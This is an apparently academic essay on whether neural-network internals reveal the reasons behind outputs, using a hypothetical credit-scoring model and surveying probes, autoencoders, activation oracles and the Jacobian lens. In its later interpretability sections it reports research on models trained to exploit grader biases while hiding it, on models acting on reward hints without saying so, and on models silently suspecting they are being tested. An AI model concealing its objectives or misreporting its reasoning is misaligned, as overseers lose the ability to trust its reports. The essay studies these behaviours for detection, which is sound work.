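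Cappelen and Dever choose between rival theories by adapting a principle of Timothy Williamson's. In Williamson's example, Alex, who thinks he can read character from faces, looks at Bea and attributes three traits to her. He is wrong about all three, but a stranger in New Zealand happens to have them. Alex's "she" still refers to Bea, even though more of his beliefs would be true if it referred to the stranger, because Bea is the one he can know something about, if only that she is in front of him. Williamson therefore favours interpretations that maximise the speaker's knowledge over ones that maximise how many of his beliefs are true. Cappelen and Dever want to maximise the *interpreter's* knowledge instead. On their view, the right theory of SmartCredit's outputs is the one that lets us learn the most from them.

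This has an odd consequence, which they work through themselves. Suppose SmartCredit is bad at judging bitcoin speculators. We could take a bad score to mean "high risk", which would often be wrong about speculators, or "high risk or a bitcoin speculator", which would be right more often. Which reading is more informative depends on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them, so a new lending policy could change what the same score means. That may be tolerable for an output, since its purpose is to inform the bank. It is much harder to accept in an answer to Lucie's third question, because what SmartCredit took into account in her case shouldn't depend on what the bank would find most instructive to believe.

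Cappelen and Dever develop their theory for outputs and postpone the harder task of saying what a network's inner states are about. Pat labelled applicants, but she never labelled a pattern of activation in the middle of the network as standing for late payments. The training that connects "550" to creditworthiness doesn't directly connect that pattern to anything, so something else must determine what the pattern is about.

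### Two networks with the same weights

To see how much externalism establishes about inner states, suppose a forestry service trains a network to predict, on a scale from 1 to 1000, how likely young trees are to survive the winter. By an unlikely coincidence, its records contain the same lists of integers as the bank's, in the same order and with the same target scores. The two networks also start from the same weights. Training is arithmetic on these numbers, so if both networks are trained by the same procedure, they end up identical. Yet the 41st integer in each list is the applicant's number of late payments in the bank's records and the number of late frosts in the forestry service's.

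Given Lucie's list of integers, one network outputs 550. Given an identical list describing a young oak, the other network also outputs 550. In both networks, a pattern of activation, P, grows stronger as the 41st integer rises, and erasing P raises the score. Any experiment would give the same result on either network. Yet it would be plainly wrong to tell Lucie that SmartCredit lowered her score because of frost. If P is about anything, it is about late payments in the bank's network and late frosts in the forest's, and this difference depends entirely on where the integers came from. The second premise is therefore correct, since internal structure doesn't settle content.

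But we can still learn a lot from the weights that the two networks share. Suppose P doesn't respond to the 17th integer, directly or indirectly. Once the bank tells us that this integer is income, it is very hard to maintain that P is about income. Suppose also that the score in the bank's network falls twice as fast after the third late payment as before it. The score in the other network then does the same after the third late frost. So researchers can learn how the score depends on whatever P counts before they know what that is. With the bank's list of what each integer stands for, they can turn that finding into a statement about Lucie.

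The case gets harder if the bank loses SmartCredit and installs a copy of the forestry network. The copy's states are about frost if content depends on training history, but about late payments from the day of installation if content depends on current use. Cappelen and Dever raise similar puzzles. They ask whether a network trained on duck photographs in Oslo is still about ducks when it is emailed to Austin. They also describe a program that reports whether it is safe to go outdoors, where "safe" concerns Oslo when Albert runs it there and Stockholm when Beth runs it there. They find it plausible that many of these questions have no settled answers yet, and that the answers will depend on how people decide to treat such systems. This probably matters little to Lucie, because on either theory her score would have been higher if she had paid on time.

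### Inferential role and structural correspondence

Other theories, called *inferential-role* theories, tie content more closely to internal structure. They hold that a state gets its meaning from what leads to it and what follows from it. The standard example is the word "and". Someone means *and*, wherever she grew up, if she infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers A and B separately from "A and B". Cappelen and Dever themselves call this kind of theory natural for such words. On this view, researchers might be able to read some of SmartCredit's logic off its weights. For example, they might find a neuron that is active only when two other neurons are both active, and conclude that it computes "and".

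Even saying that the neuron computes "and" requires some information from outside the network. It does compute "and" if activity stands for "true". But if activity stands for "false", the same wiring computes "or", because the neuron outputs "false" only when both of its inputs are "false". The problem is worse for ordinary content, since late payments play the same role in SmartCredit as late frosts do in its twin. Someone who thinks a state's role settles what it is about can count the links from the world to the inputs, and from the outputs to loans or trees, as part of that role. That distinguishes Lucie from the oak, but the role is then no longer internal.

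According to theories of *structural correspondence*, a representation works like a map. *What the hell is a representation anyway*, a forum post on AI interpretability, uses maps to distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation (the lines on the paper) from its *content* (the territory). A map of Norway is about Norway partly because the distances between its dots match the distances between the towns. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers have applied such theories to neural networks for decades, and more recently to language models. If a network had a separate pattern for each of a hundred Norwegian towns, and the patterns were arranged like the towns, the match would be hard to explain as chance.

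One objection is that a structural match is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell in 1928 that any collection with enough members can be given any structure by choosing the right relations between its members. A map of a hundred towns in Norway would then match a hundred bottles of wine just as well. The usual reply is that a correspondence counts only if the system uses it, as a hiker does when she decides from the map how far to walk before dark. This rules out the wine, but it depends on what the hiker does with the map in Norway as well as on the map's structure.

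### What the Othello experiments found

The most detailed evidence about internal structure and content comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a list of the moves so far. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on where the other discs are. The researchers gave the model no rules or picture of the board, yet it reliably produces legal moves, even for games that weren't in its training data.

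To test whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations. The probes were accurate, but as with the probe for late payments, this was only weak evidence. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare such a success to recovering a word from the ripples that block letters make in a pond, even though the pond doesn't represent the word. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed a board that differed in one square, which also changed the set of legal moves. The network's predictions shifted to match the altered board, although the list of moves it had received was the same.

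The pond is also a problem for the view that only external relations matter. The letters caused the ripples, and the ripples carry information about the letters, but no process in the pond uses this information. To find such a process in a network, we have to look inside it.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then discovered a simpler code. The earlier probes were nonlinear, meaning that they did some fairly complicated processing of their own. Nanda's team found that a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was enough if it sorted squares into MINE, YOURS and EMPTY from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of into black, white and empty. They could then edit the board by addition:

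x′ = x + αp

Here x is the list of activations that each layer adds to as it passes through the network, p is the direction for MINE, YOURS or EMPTY at a given square, and α sets how strong the push is. Pushing towards MINE at every layer turns an opponent's disc into the player's own, and pushing towards EMPTY removes a disc.

External facts leave open whether Othello-GPT represents the colour of the pieces or their ownership. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other, and the game records used to train the network fit both. Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about frogs. If all and only flies are small, dark, flying things, evolutionary history doesn't settle whether a frog's state is about flies or about small, dark, flying things. The arrangement of Othello-GPT's activations gives us some reason to think it represents ownership, which nobody could have got from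 the game records. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a more complicated probe can still recover the colours.

The activations can't show that what they represent is a game of Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares finding the board state in them to finding that an animal which calls out legal moves has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your game. The seeds are strong evidence that the animal has been keeping track, but they represent your game because it was following you. If it had been following your neighbours, and they had made the same moves, the same seeds would represent their game.

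Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. We could therefore rename every square after the one it lands on, so that c4 becomes f5, both in the moves and in the labels on the network's patterns. Every probe and intervention would still fit the rules. A pattern is about c4 rather than f5 because of which symbol people used for each square when they wrote down the games.

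*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) later argued that the recovered board applies only to the game on which the network was trained and leaves out the mechanism that generates the moves. This is a good reason not to read too much into the phrase "world model", since a record of where the discs are doesn't explain why players move as they do and doesn't apply to chess. But the criticism doesn't undermine the evidence from the interventions, and a pattern can be about one square of a board without being part of a general model.

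### How researchers label features

Interpretability researchers rarely try to work out what a network's states are about from its weights alone. A common way to label a feature is to run many inputs through the network, collect those that activate the feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. If they are all pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or passages about it, the feature is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". But the researcher recognises the bridge from knowledge she didn't get from the network. The Othello teams also relied on outside facts, since they used the true positions of the discs to train their probes.

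In Williams and colleagues' first rough definition, a feature involves a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition that the model uses in some task. They also complain that researchers use "feature" both for the thing that represents, such as a direction among the activations, and for what it represents, such as a bridge. This confusion may make the research seem more purely about the model's internals than it is. Cappelen and Dever include attempts to extract content from computational details among the wrong ways to think about AI, and give tools for visualising features as their example. Their criticism applies to someone who thinks a pattern's meaning depends only on the pattern itself, but most labelling of features doesn't depend on that belief.

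Externalism does expose a weakness in the practice. Suppose P also becomes stronger for applicants who never paid late but whose old bank recorded some payments twice. If a feature is about whatever activates it, then P is about late payments or double entries, and it can never be wrong. To say that P *misrepresents* these people, a researcher needs a standard for what P should respond to, perhaps based on what training rewarded or how the rest of the network uses P. Her label also depends on the inputs she chooses. If she tests P only on people in their twenties, she may be mistaken about pensioners. And a label is usually a word or phrase, whereas a reason is more like a whole statement, which is partly why David Chalmers and others want to extract whole propositions from networks.

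### A researcher with the training records

Suppose a researcher has all the information an externalist could require: SmartCredit's weights, the bank's list of what each integer stands for, the training cases and a record of how the bank uses the scores. She finds that P tracks the number of late payments and lowers the score, and that late payments in the training cases were associated with low scores from the human assessors. She concludes that P is about late payments. Externalism gives her no reason to withdraw this conclusion. It implies only that she couldn't have reached it from the weights alone.

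The records list both Lucie's late payments and her interest in French film, and they would look the same whichever of the two the network ignored. This counts against a reply Cappelen and Dever might make, that the records alone settle what the network's states are about.

Cappelen and Dever pose a puzzle about a program that doctors train to detect cancer. The program goes on adjusting its categories afterwards, until it often disagrees with the original labels. It may have become better than the doctors at finding cancer, it may have found a medically sounder category than cancer, or it may be tracking some meaningless combination of chemicals in the blood. Cappelen and Dever say that no simple application of Kripke's model will decide between these possibilities. Anyone trying to decide would want to know both how the patients fared and which features of the blood the program now relies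 on.

Even with all this evidence, the researcher may not be able to determine exactly what P is about. The weights and records might fit "late payments" and "payments that a bank recorded as late" equally well. Every theory of content faces this problem, including Cappelen and Dever's, so it gives no special reason to avoid looking inside the network. The difference could still matter to an applicant whose old bank wrongly recorded her payments as late. If P is about late payments, SmartCredit has misrepresented her, but if P is about what banks recorded, SmartCredit has correctly represented a false record.

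## Methods that put internal states into sentences

A researcher who has correctly labelled the pattern P "late payments" still can't tell Lucie what SmartCredit represented as true of her. The label fits whether the network represents her as having paid late or as never having paid late. Chalmers (2025) therefore argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should look for whole propositions as well as concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

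He also wants to know the system's attitude to the proposition. A lending system might believe that members of some group often fail to get loans, or it might have that outcome as a goal. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states *propositional attitudes*.

Chalmers only requires a network to have "generalized" attitudes, not a mind. Even a thermostat can have these attitudes, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. Sellars's thermometer would presumably also count as representing the temperature, so having a generalized attitude is not enough to put a system in the space of reasons.

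### Chalmers's thought log

The research programme aims to produce a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes that another program compiles from facts about the system's computation. In Chalmers's small example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining is also disposed to believe that it is raining or Paris is in Peru, and so on without end. The log would have to include only attitudes that are active or important.

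The idea comes from radical interpretation, a project in the philosophy of mind. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and nothing else about him, and asked how we could work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson, who had named the project a year earlier, allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour. Chalmers sides with Lewis but replaces the physical facts about Karl with facts about a network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Nobody has such complete knowledge of a real person, as Lewis admitted, but engineers come close to having it for a network.

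Chalmers also lets the interpreter use facts about the network's surroundings, so he can accept that internal structure alone doesn't determine content. When those facts are missing, he would settle for narrow content.

The interpreter also needs a principle for inferring attitudes from these facts. Chalmers finds two in most theories of content. One is that a state's content depends on the *information* it carries, which probes test for. The other is that it depends on the state's *use* in the system, which interventions test for. He thinks a good theory probably needs both.

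He finds that each of the current techniques falls short of a thought log. *Causal tracing* locates a fact by damaging a model's activations, then restoring the original ones to see which bring back the right answer. Researchers used it to find where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They then altered that layer so that the model's output placed the tower in Rome and advised tourists to fly there. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower", though we would expect that answer from a system that believes the tower is in Rome. The technique also handles only one fact at a time, and somebody has to think of the fact first.

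Probes have that second problem too, and training one requires knowing when the proposition is true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues got further by combining probes. One picks out names, another picks out countries, and a third detects which name the model has bound to which country. Together they can produce a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy." This works for statements whose form the researchers chose beforehand.

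*Sparse autoencoders* are networks that researchers train to copy activations through a very wide middle layer in which nearly every unit must be zero. They don't require a list of facts. In the study Chalmers discusses, the largest had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable (though the language model under study did the interpreting). But sparse autoencoders mostly yield concepts rather than sentences, and some units may not even represent concepts. One unit was active when the model flattered the user, but the model may not have been using the concept of flattery, since a person can be a flatterer without ever thinking "I am flattering him".

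A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, but it can misreport what produced the answer.

Chalmers would like to add *reason logging*, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial role in forming the second. For Lucie, such a log might link "this applicant has paid late three times" to "this applicant is a high risk". That would be a big improvement on 100,000 integers. But something can play a substantial role in forming an attitude without being a reason for it, and the log would include it anyway. For example, seeing the word "ocean" played a role when Nisbett and Wilson's students thought of Tide, though none of them took the ocean to count in favour of a detergent.

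### Hornischer and Leitgeb's reasons vectors

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer their method as a first step in Chalmers's programme. They work with epistemic reasons, which are reasons for believing something, and treat them as similar to physical forces. Black clouds push someone towards believing that it will rain, a weather forecast pushes her further, and the two pushes add up. Leitgeb turned this idea into a set of axioms, which lead to the following definitions:

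- A *possible world* is a situation in which someone could use the network, such as one past applicant together with the facts about her. The researcher chooses a finite set of them.
- A *proposition* is the set of worlds in which it is true. "The applicant has paid late" is the set of applicants who have paid late.
- A *belief* assigns a probability to every world.
- A *reason* assigns a number to every world, which says how strongly it favours that world being the actual one.

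If b is a belief and x is a reason with the value xₖ at world k, then updating b on x multiplies the probability of each world by e to the power xₖ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which x speaks for a proposition A is

strength = ½ log (odds of A after the update ÷ odds of A before it)

where the odds of A are the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive strength means that x speaks for A, and a negative one means that it speaks against.

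To apply this to a neuron, the researcher runs the network once on each world and records the neuron's activation. The list of activations is the neuron's *reasons vector*. For a group of neurons, she adds their vectors. The method needs no further training, so it takes much less compute than a sparse autoencoder.

Suppose the worlds are four past applicants, all equally probable at the start, and the neuron has these activations:

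| Applicant | Activation | e to that power | Has paid late | Follows French film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 7.39 | yes | yes |
| Ben | 1 | 2.72 | yes | no |
| Cal | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Dee | 0 | 1 | no | no |

The odds that the applicant has paid late start at 1. After the update they are (7.39 + 2.72) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.05, and half the natural logarithm of 5.05 is 0.81. So the neuron speaks for "the applicant has paid late" with strength 0.81. For "the applicant follows French film", the new odds are (7.39 + 1) ÷ (2.72 + 1) = 2.26, which gives a strength of 0.41. Hornischer and Leitgeb count it as an advantage that one neuron can speak for several propositions, because real neurons often help represent more than one thing.

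The method was first tried on LeNet, a classic design for recognising handwritten digits, using 1,024 test images as the worlds. Neurons in early layers supported any digit only weakly, and those in later layers did so more strongly. In the final layer, the neuron for each digit strongly supported that digit, and the other nine neurons counted against it.

To check that these readings tracked what the network did, they intervened on a layer of 128 neurons. They took images of a given digit, picked the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit, and replaced each one's activation a with m − 3a, where m was its average activation. For every digit but 1, the network then always changed its answer. They also tried the harder task of making the network identify an image as a particular digit it didn't show, by altering the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for that digit. This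 worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits.

The second result is better evidence than the first. Altering 20 of 128 neurons this drastically might well spoil a correct answer no matter which ones were picked, and Hornischer and Leitgeb don't report what happens when the 20 are chosen at random. Random damage is much less likely to produce one particular wrong digit out of nine.

They also applied the method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Using sentences that another program had ranked by sentiment, they found the five positions in the model's final layer that most strongly indicated a positive film review. They altered those five and the five that most strongly indicated a negative one, then tested the model on 500 new sentences. The model now classified as negative 97.9 per cent of the reviews it had correctly called positive. The opposite change worked in 98.6 per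 cent of cases. Because there were only two possible answers, a comparison with random positions would have been useful here too. But the model answered with a word when they selected the positions and with a letter, "a" or "b", when they tested them, so it is unlikely that they had just found the positions that produce the word "positive".

Hornischer and Leitgeb then trained a LeNet model to have stronger reasons, by rewarding it when the output neuron for each digit was a strong reason for that digit. The model was as accurate as an ordinary copy, but when they added noise designed to mislead the networks, its accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent and the ordinary copy's to 27.1 per cent. A different way of rewarding good reasons made the interventions work much better but didn't protect against the noise. So a network can do better on one measure of having good reasons without becoming more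 robust, and it isn't obvious which measure is the right one.

### Whether "speaks for" means more than correlation

Suppose the neuron in the table only counts late payments, of which Ana has two and Ben one. It receives no information about films, yet its association with "the applicant follows French film" has strength 0.41, because Ana happens to follow it. If Ben and Dee had been the film fans, the strength would have been −0.41. A larger sample would remove chance associations like this one, but if people who pay late do watch more French films, the association will remain in a sample of any size.

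The ratio of the new odds to the old is a Bayes factor, the standard measure of how much a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis. The strength therefore measures how far the researcher, or an imaginary agent with the researcher's starting probabilities, would move towards the proposition if they treated the activation as evidence in this way. The neuron needn't believe anything, any more than Sellars's thermometer does.

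The calculation also ignores everything that happens after the neuron, so in Chalmers's terms the reasons vector measures information but not use. The vector would be the same even if the rest of the network gave the neuron's output a weight of zero.

A larger number doesn't necessarily mean that the network has a stronger reason. If a neuron outputs its total when that is positive and zero otherwise, we can double everything coming into it and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's behavior. The activations in the table then become 4, 2, 0 and 0, and the strength for late payment rises from 0.81 to 1.72.

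Hornischer and Leitgeb can fairly reply that they don't rely on the vectors alone, because their interventions test whether the network uses a neuron. The method is therefore a quick way to guess which neurons matter for a proposition, with a separate experiment to confirm the guess. But the experiment on film reviews would have had the same result if the positions carried something that merely accompanies a positive review, such as enthusiastic vocabulary. Separating the two would require reviews that have one without the other, such as negative reviews that use enthusiastic words sarcastically.

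### Training a model to describe activations

Other researchers let a language model write the sentence. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. A user could ask, for example, whether the other model is treating a conversation as a test.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the usual training, which has three parts. In the first, the oracle answers questions about activations taken from conversations. The researchers already know the answers, for example because they instructed the model to talk about quantum mechanics. In the second, the oracle does yes-or-no classification tasks. In the third, it receives activations from ordinary text and predicts the words that came before or after. The activations enter the oracle after its second layer,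 scaled to match the oracle's own activations.

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles also work in settings unlike their training, and that they match or beat the best existing tools on tests where investigators must uncover something about a model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* criticizes both the conversations and the word-prediction task, and proposes better conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger signal.

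An oracle that gives the right answer may not have found it in the activations. Because it is a language model, it can use its general knowledge to guess the answer from the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for some oracles trained for the study with a simple recipe, rewording a question could shift scores by 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

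Their own method does without the question. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce h again. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

‖h − reconstruction‖²

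which is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstructed one. The thought behind this is that a description from which someone can rebuild the activation must contain much of what was in it. The finished systems captured between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English, so two copies of the same model could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

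The verbalizer's fluent style comes from an earlier stage of training. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude read passages of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to imitate these guesses, and they acknowledge that this suggests to it what to say. The verbalizer will therefore produce plausible reports of thoughts whether or not it has read any, so their plausibility is no evidence that they are true.

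### How researchers check the descriptions

Claims about the text the model was reading are the easiest to check, and many are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur when they applied the verbalizer to neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to be much use for judging a single claim. The rate of false claims barely changed during training, even as the reconstructions improved. It is hard to say whether claims about what the model is thinking are equally unreliable, since there is nothing comparable to check them against.

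A second kind of test measures whether someone reading the description can predict facts that the researchers already know. Performance on five such tests improved with training. These results don't establish that the verbalizer detects anything hidden, because a language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all of them.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the verbalizer's description mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single point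 in the prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector of the same kind.

This is better evidence than their similar experiment on a rhyming poem, where they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and the model then wrote about a mouse roughly half the time. That edit contained the word they hoped to see, so it might simply have made that word more likely. Here the edit introduced "penalty", which is not a number, and the model's choice changed in the direction one would expect if it had been taking the reward into account. But whether the model chose even numbers at all depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour in the public version of the model.

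Researchers can also test a method on a model they have trained to behave oddly for a known reason. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it would put chocolate in a recipe because it had learned that graders gave chocolate higher scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators various tools and asked them to find the cause of the odd behaviour. Investigators with a verbalizer could do this even without access to the training data, and the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

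Since the researchers knew exactly what they had planted, this result is unusually clear evidence that the method can reveal what a model has learned. It is less clear as evidence about what a particular activation contains. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so the invented study was in its own weights too. When it mentions graders' love of chocolate, that information may come from the omelette recipe's activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. The source doesn't matter to an investigator looking for a hidden objective, but it does matter to someone who wants to know why the model put chocolate in this particular omelette.

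Sometimes researchers don't know a model's true internal state and can't plant one to check the descriptions against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They varied conditions that ought to raise or lower suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. The descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making test questions more realistic tended to reduce the mentions. These results go in the expected direction, but the percentages don't measure how suspicious the model is. In one test, the model said in its answer that it suspected a test, but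 the descriptions of the words right next to that remark missed it.

### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues identify which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. This leaves less room for invention because no second model writes the description.

If we change an activation slightly in a middle layer, the activations in the final layer change slightly in response. The *Jacobian* is the table of numbers that records how much each final value changes for a small change in each earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text:

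J = average of ∂h_final ⁄ ∂h

Multiplying an activation h by J estimates h's typical effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The result, called the *Jacobian lens*, is a ranked list of words. Because J is an average, the list shows which words h generally disposes the model to output, even if the model never outputs them on this occasion.

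The researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the predicted new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

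To rule out the possibility that the vector for "ant" already contained a bit of "6", Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers directly. The animal swap took effect in earlier layers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. The researchers also swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed each answer to the one for China. Merely promoting one word would not easily explain this, because each prompt called for a different word. However, across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked in only 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 when they doubled the swaps' strength.

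Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The lens has the same limitation that Chalmers sees in sparse autoencoders, since it gives a list of words rather than a proposition. If "spider" is on the list, the model might be representing that the animal is a spider, or it might be considering that idea and rejecting it, and the list doesn't show which. The swap experiments settle this for the question about legs, because the model's answer depends on it having accepted that the animal is a spider.

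### Representing a proposition and treating it as a reason

Even when a description has passed these tests and we are confident that the model represents its content, we still don't have the model's reason. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and set it different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of them. They then swapped it for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence slipped into the text. The results were similar for all eight passages.

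The model used the same representation in two of the tasks but did not use it in the others, at least in the form the lens detects. A log that listed "the passage is in Spanish" would have been accurate every time, but it would have misled readers half the time if they took it to explain what the model did.

Conversely, a consideration can affect what a model does without showing up among the things it is ready to say. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length somehow. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the numbers there had no effect. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer. So if "French film" never appeared in the lens while a language model was judging a loan application, French film could still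 have affected the decision.

Even a proposition that affects the output may affect it in the wrong way to count as a reason, as the ocean did for the students. Suppose Lucie's bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model, which also gives her a 550. (SmartCredit only outputs numbers, so a copy of it couldn't serve as a verbalizer.) A description of the model's activations includes the statement that the applicant has paid late three times. When researchers change "three times" to "never" and feed the difference back into the model, the score rises to 640. This makes the late payments a good candidate for the operative consideration.

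The researchers could test whether the model treats the three late-payment entries as evidence against Lucie by telling it that her old bank wrongly recorded those payments as late. A person who had marked her down because late payers are a bad risk would then stop doing so. If the model correctly represents the entries as mistakes and still gives her a 550, they are lowering her score without serving as evidence about her.

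## Finding which reason produced an output

In his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do a thing, and do it, "yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in the commentary *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Lucie's bank might say that what went on inside the model doesn't matter, because three late payments are a good reason to mark someone down. Even so, the late payments may not be why the model produced its output.

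Suppose a landlord evicts a tenant who is three months behind with the rent and has also reported him to the council about the damp. He knows both facts, and either could make a landlord want her gone. The unpaid rent may well justify the eviction, but we can't tell whether he evicted her over the rent or to get back at her by listing the reasons he had.

Davidson thought the difference had to be causal. The rent was the landlord's reason only if wanting the money and believing she owed it caused him to act. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons couldn't be causes, and Davidson did more than anyone to change their minds. His main argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, was that we usually have many reasons for what we do but act on only one, and he saw nothing except causation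 that could distinguish that one from the others.

Epistemologists make the same distinction about beliefs. A juror might hear strong fingerprint evidence but believe the defendant is guilty because of his neck tattoos. She has good evidence for her belief, but most epistemologists would say the belief isn't justified, because she doesn't base it on that evidence. They call the link between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it the *basing relation*, and most theories of it are at least partly causal.

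If Davidson is right, "the model marked Lucie down because she paid late" is true only if information about the late payments lowered her score inside the model. Otherwise the explanation is false, however good a reason late payment would have been. This is the constraint claim, and it doesn't require a full theory of acting for a reason. According to the commentary on Davidson, his paper gives only necessary conditions for acting for a reason, but failing a necessary condition is enough to refute an explanation.

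### Causes that are not reasons

Davidson himself gave the best-known example of why causation isn't sufficient. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause exactly what they gave him a reason to do, but he doesn't let go for that reason, or even on purpose. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

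Beliefs can have deviant causes too. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills hot tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his evidence for it. Philosophers have tried for decades to say what the right sort of causal route is, but no account is generally accepted.

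The language model that replaced SmartCredit could have the same problem. Suppose that Lucie's three late-payment entries make her application longer than most, and that the model gives long applications low scores. If researchers delete the entries, her score rises, so the late payments did lower it, but only by adding length, as any other text would have. To discover this, researchers have to learn how the entries affect the score. They might find that the entries act through a feature for length, or they might replace them with three punctual payments of the same length and see whether the score stays low.

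Deviant chains are therefore a good reason to examine more of the route from input to output. But even with a complete map of that route, we couldn't tell whether it was the right sort of route for the late payments to count as the model's reason, because that depends on a theory of reasons that nobody has yet. If the map showed no route from the late payments to the score, though, the bank's explanation would be false under any causal theory.

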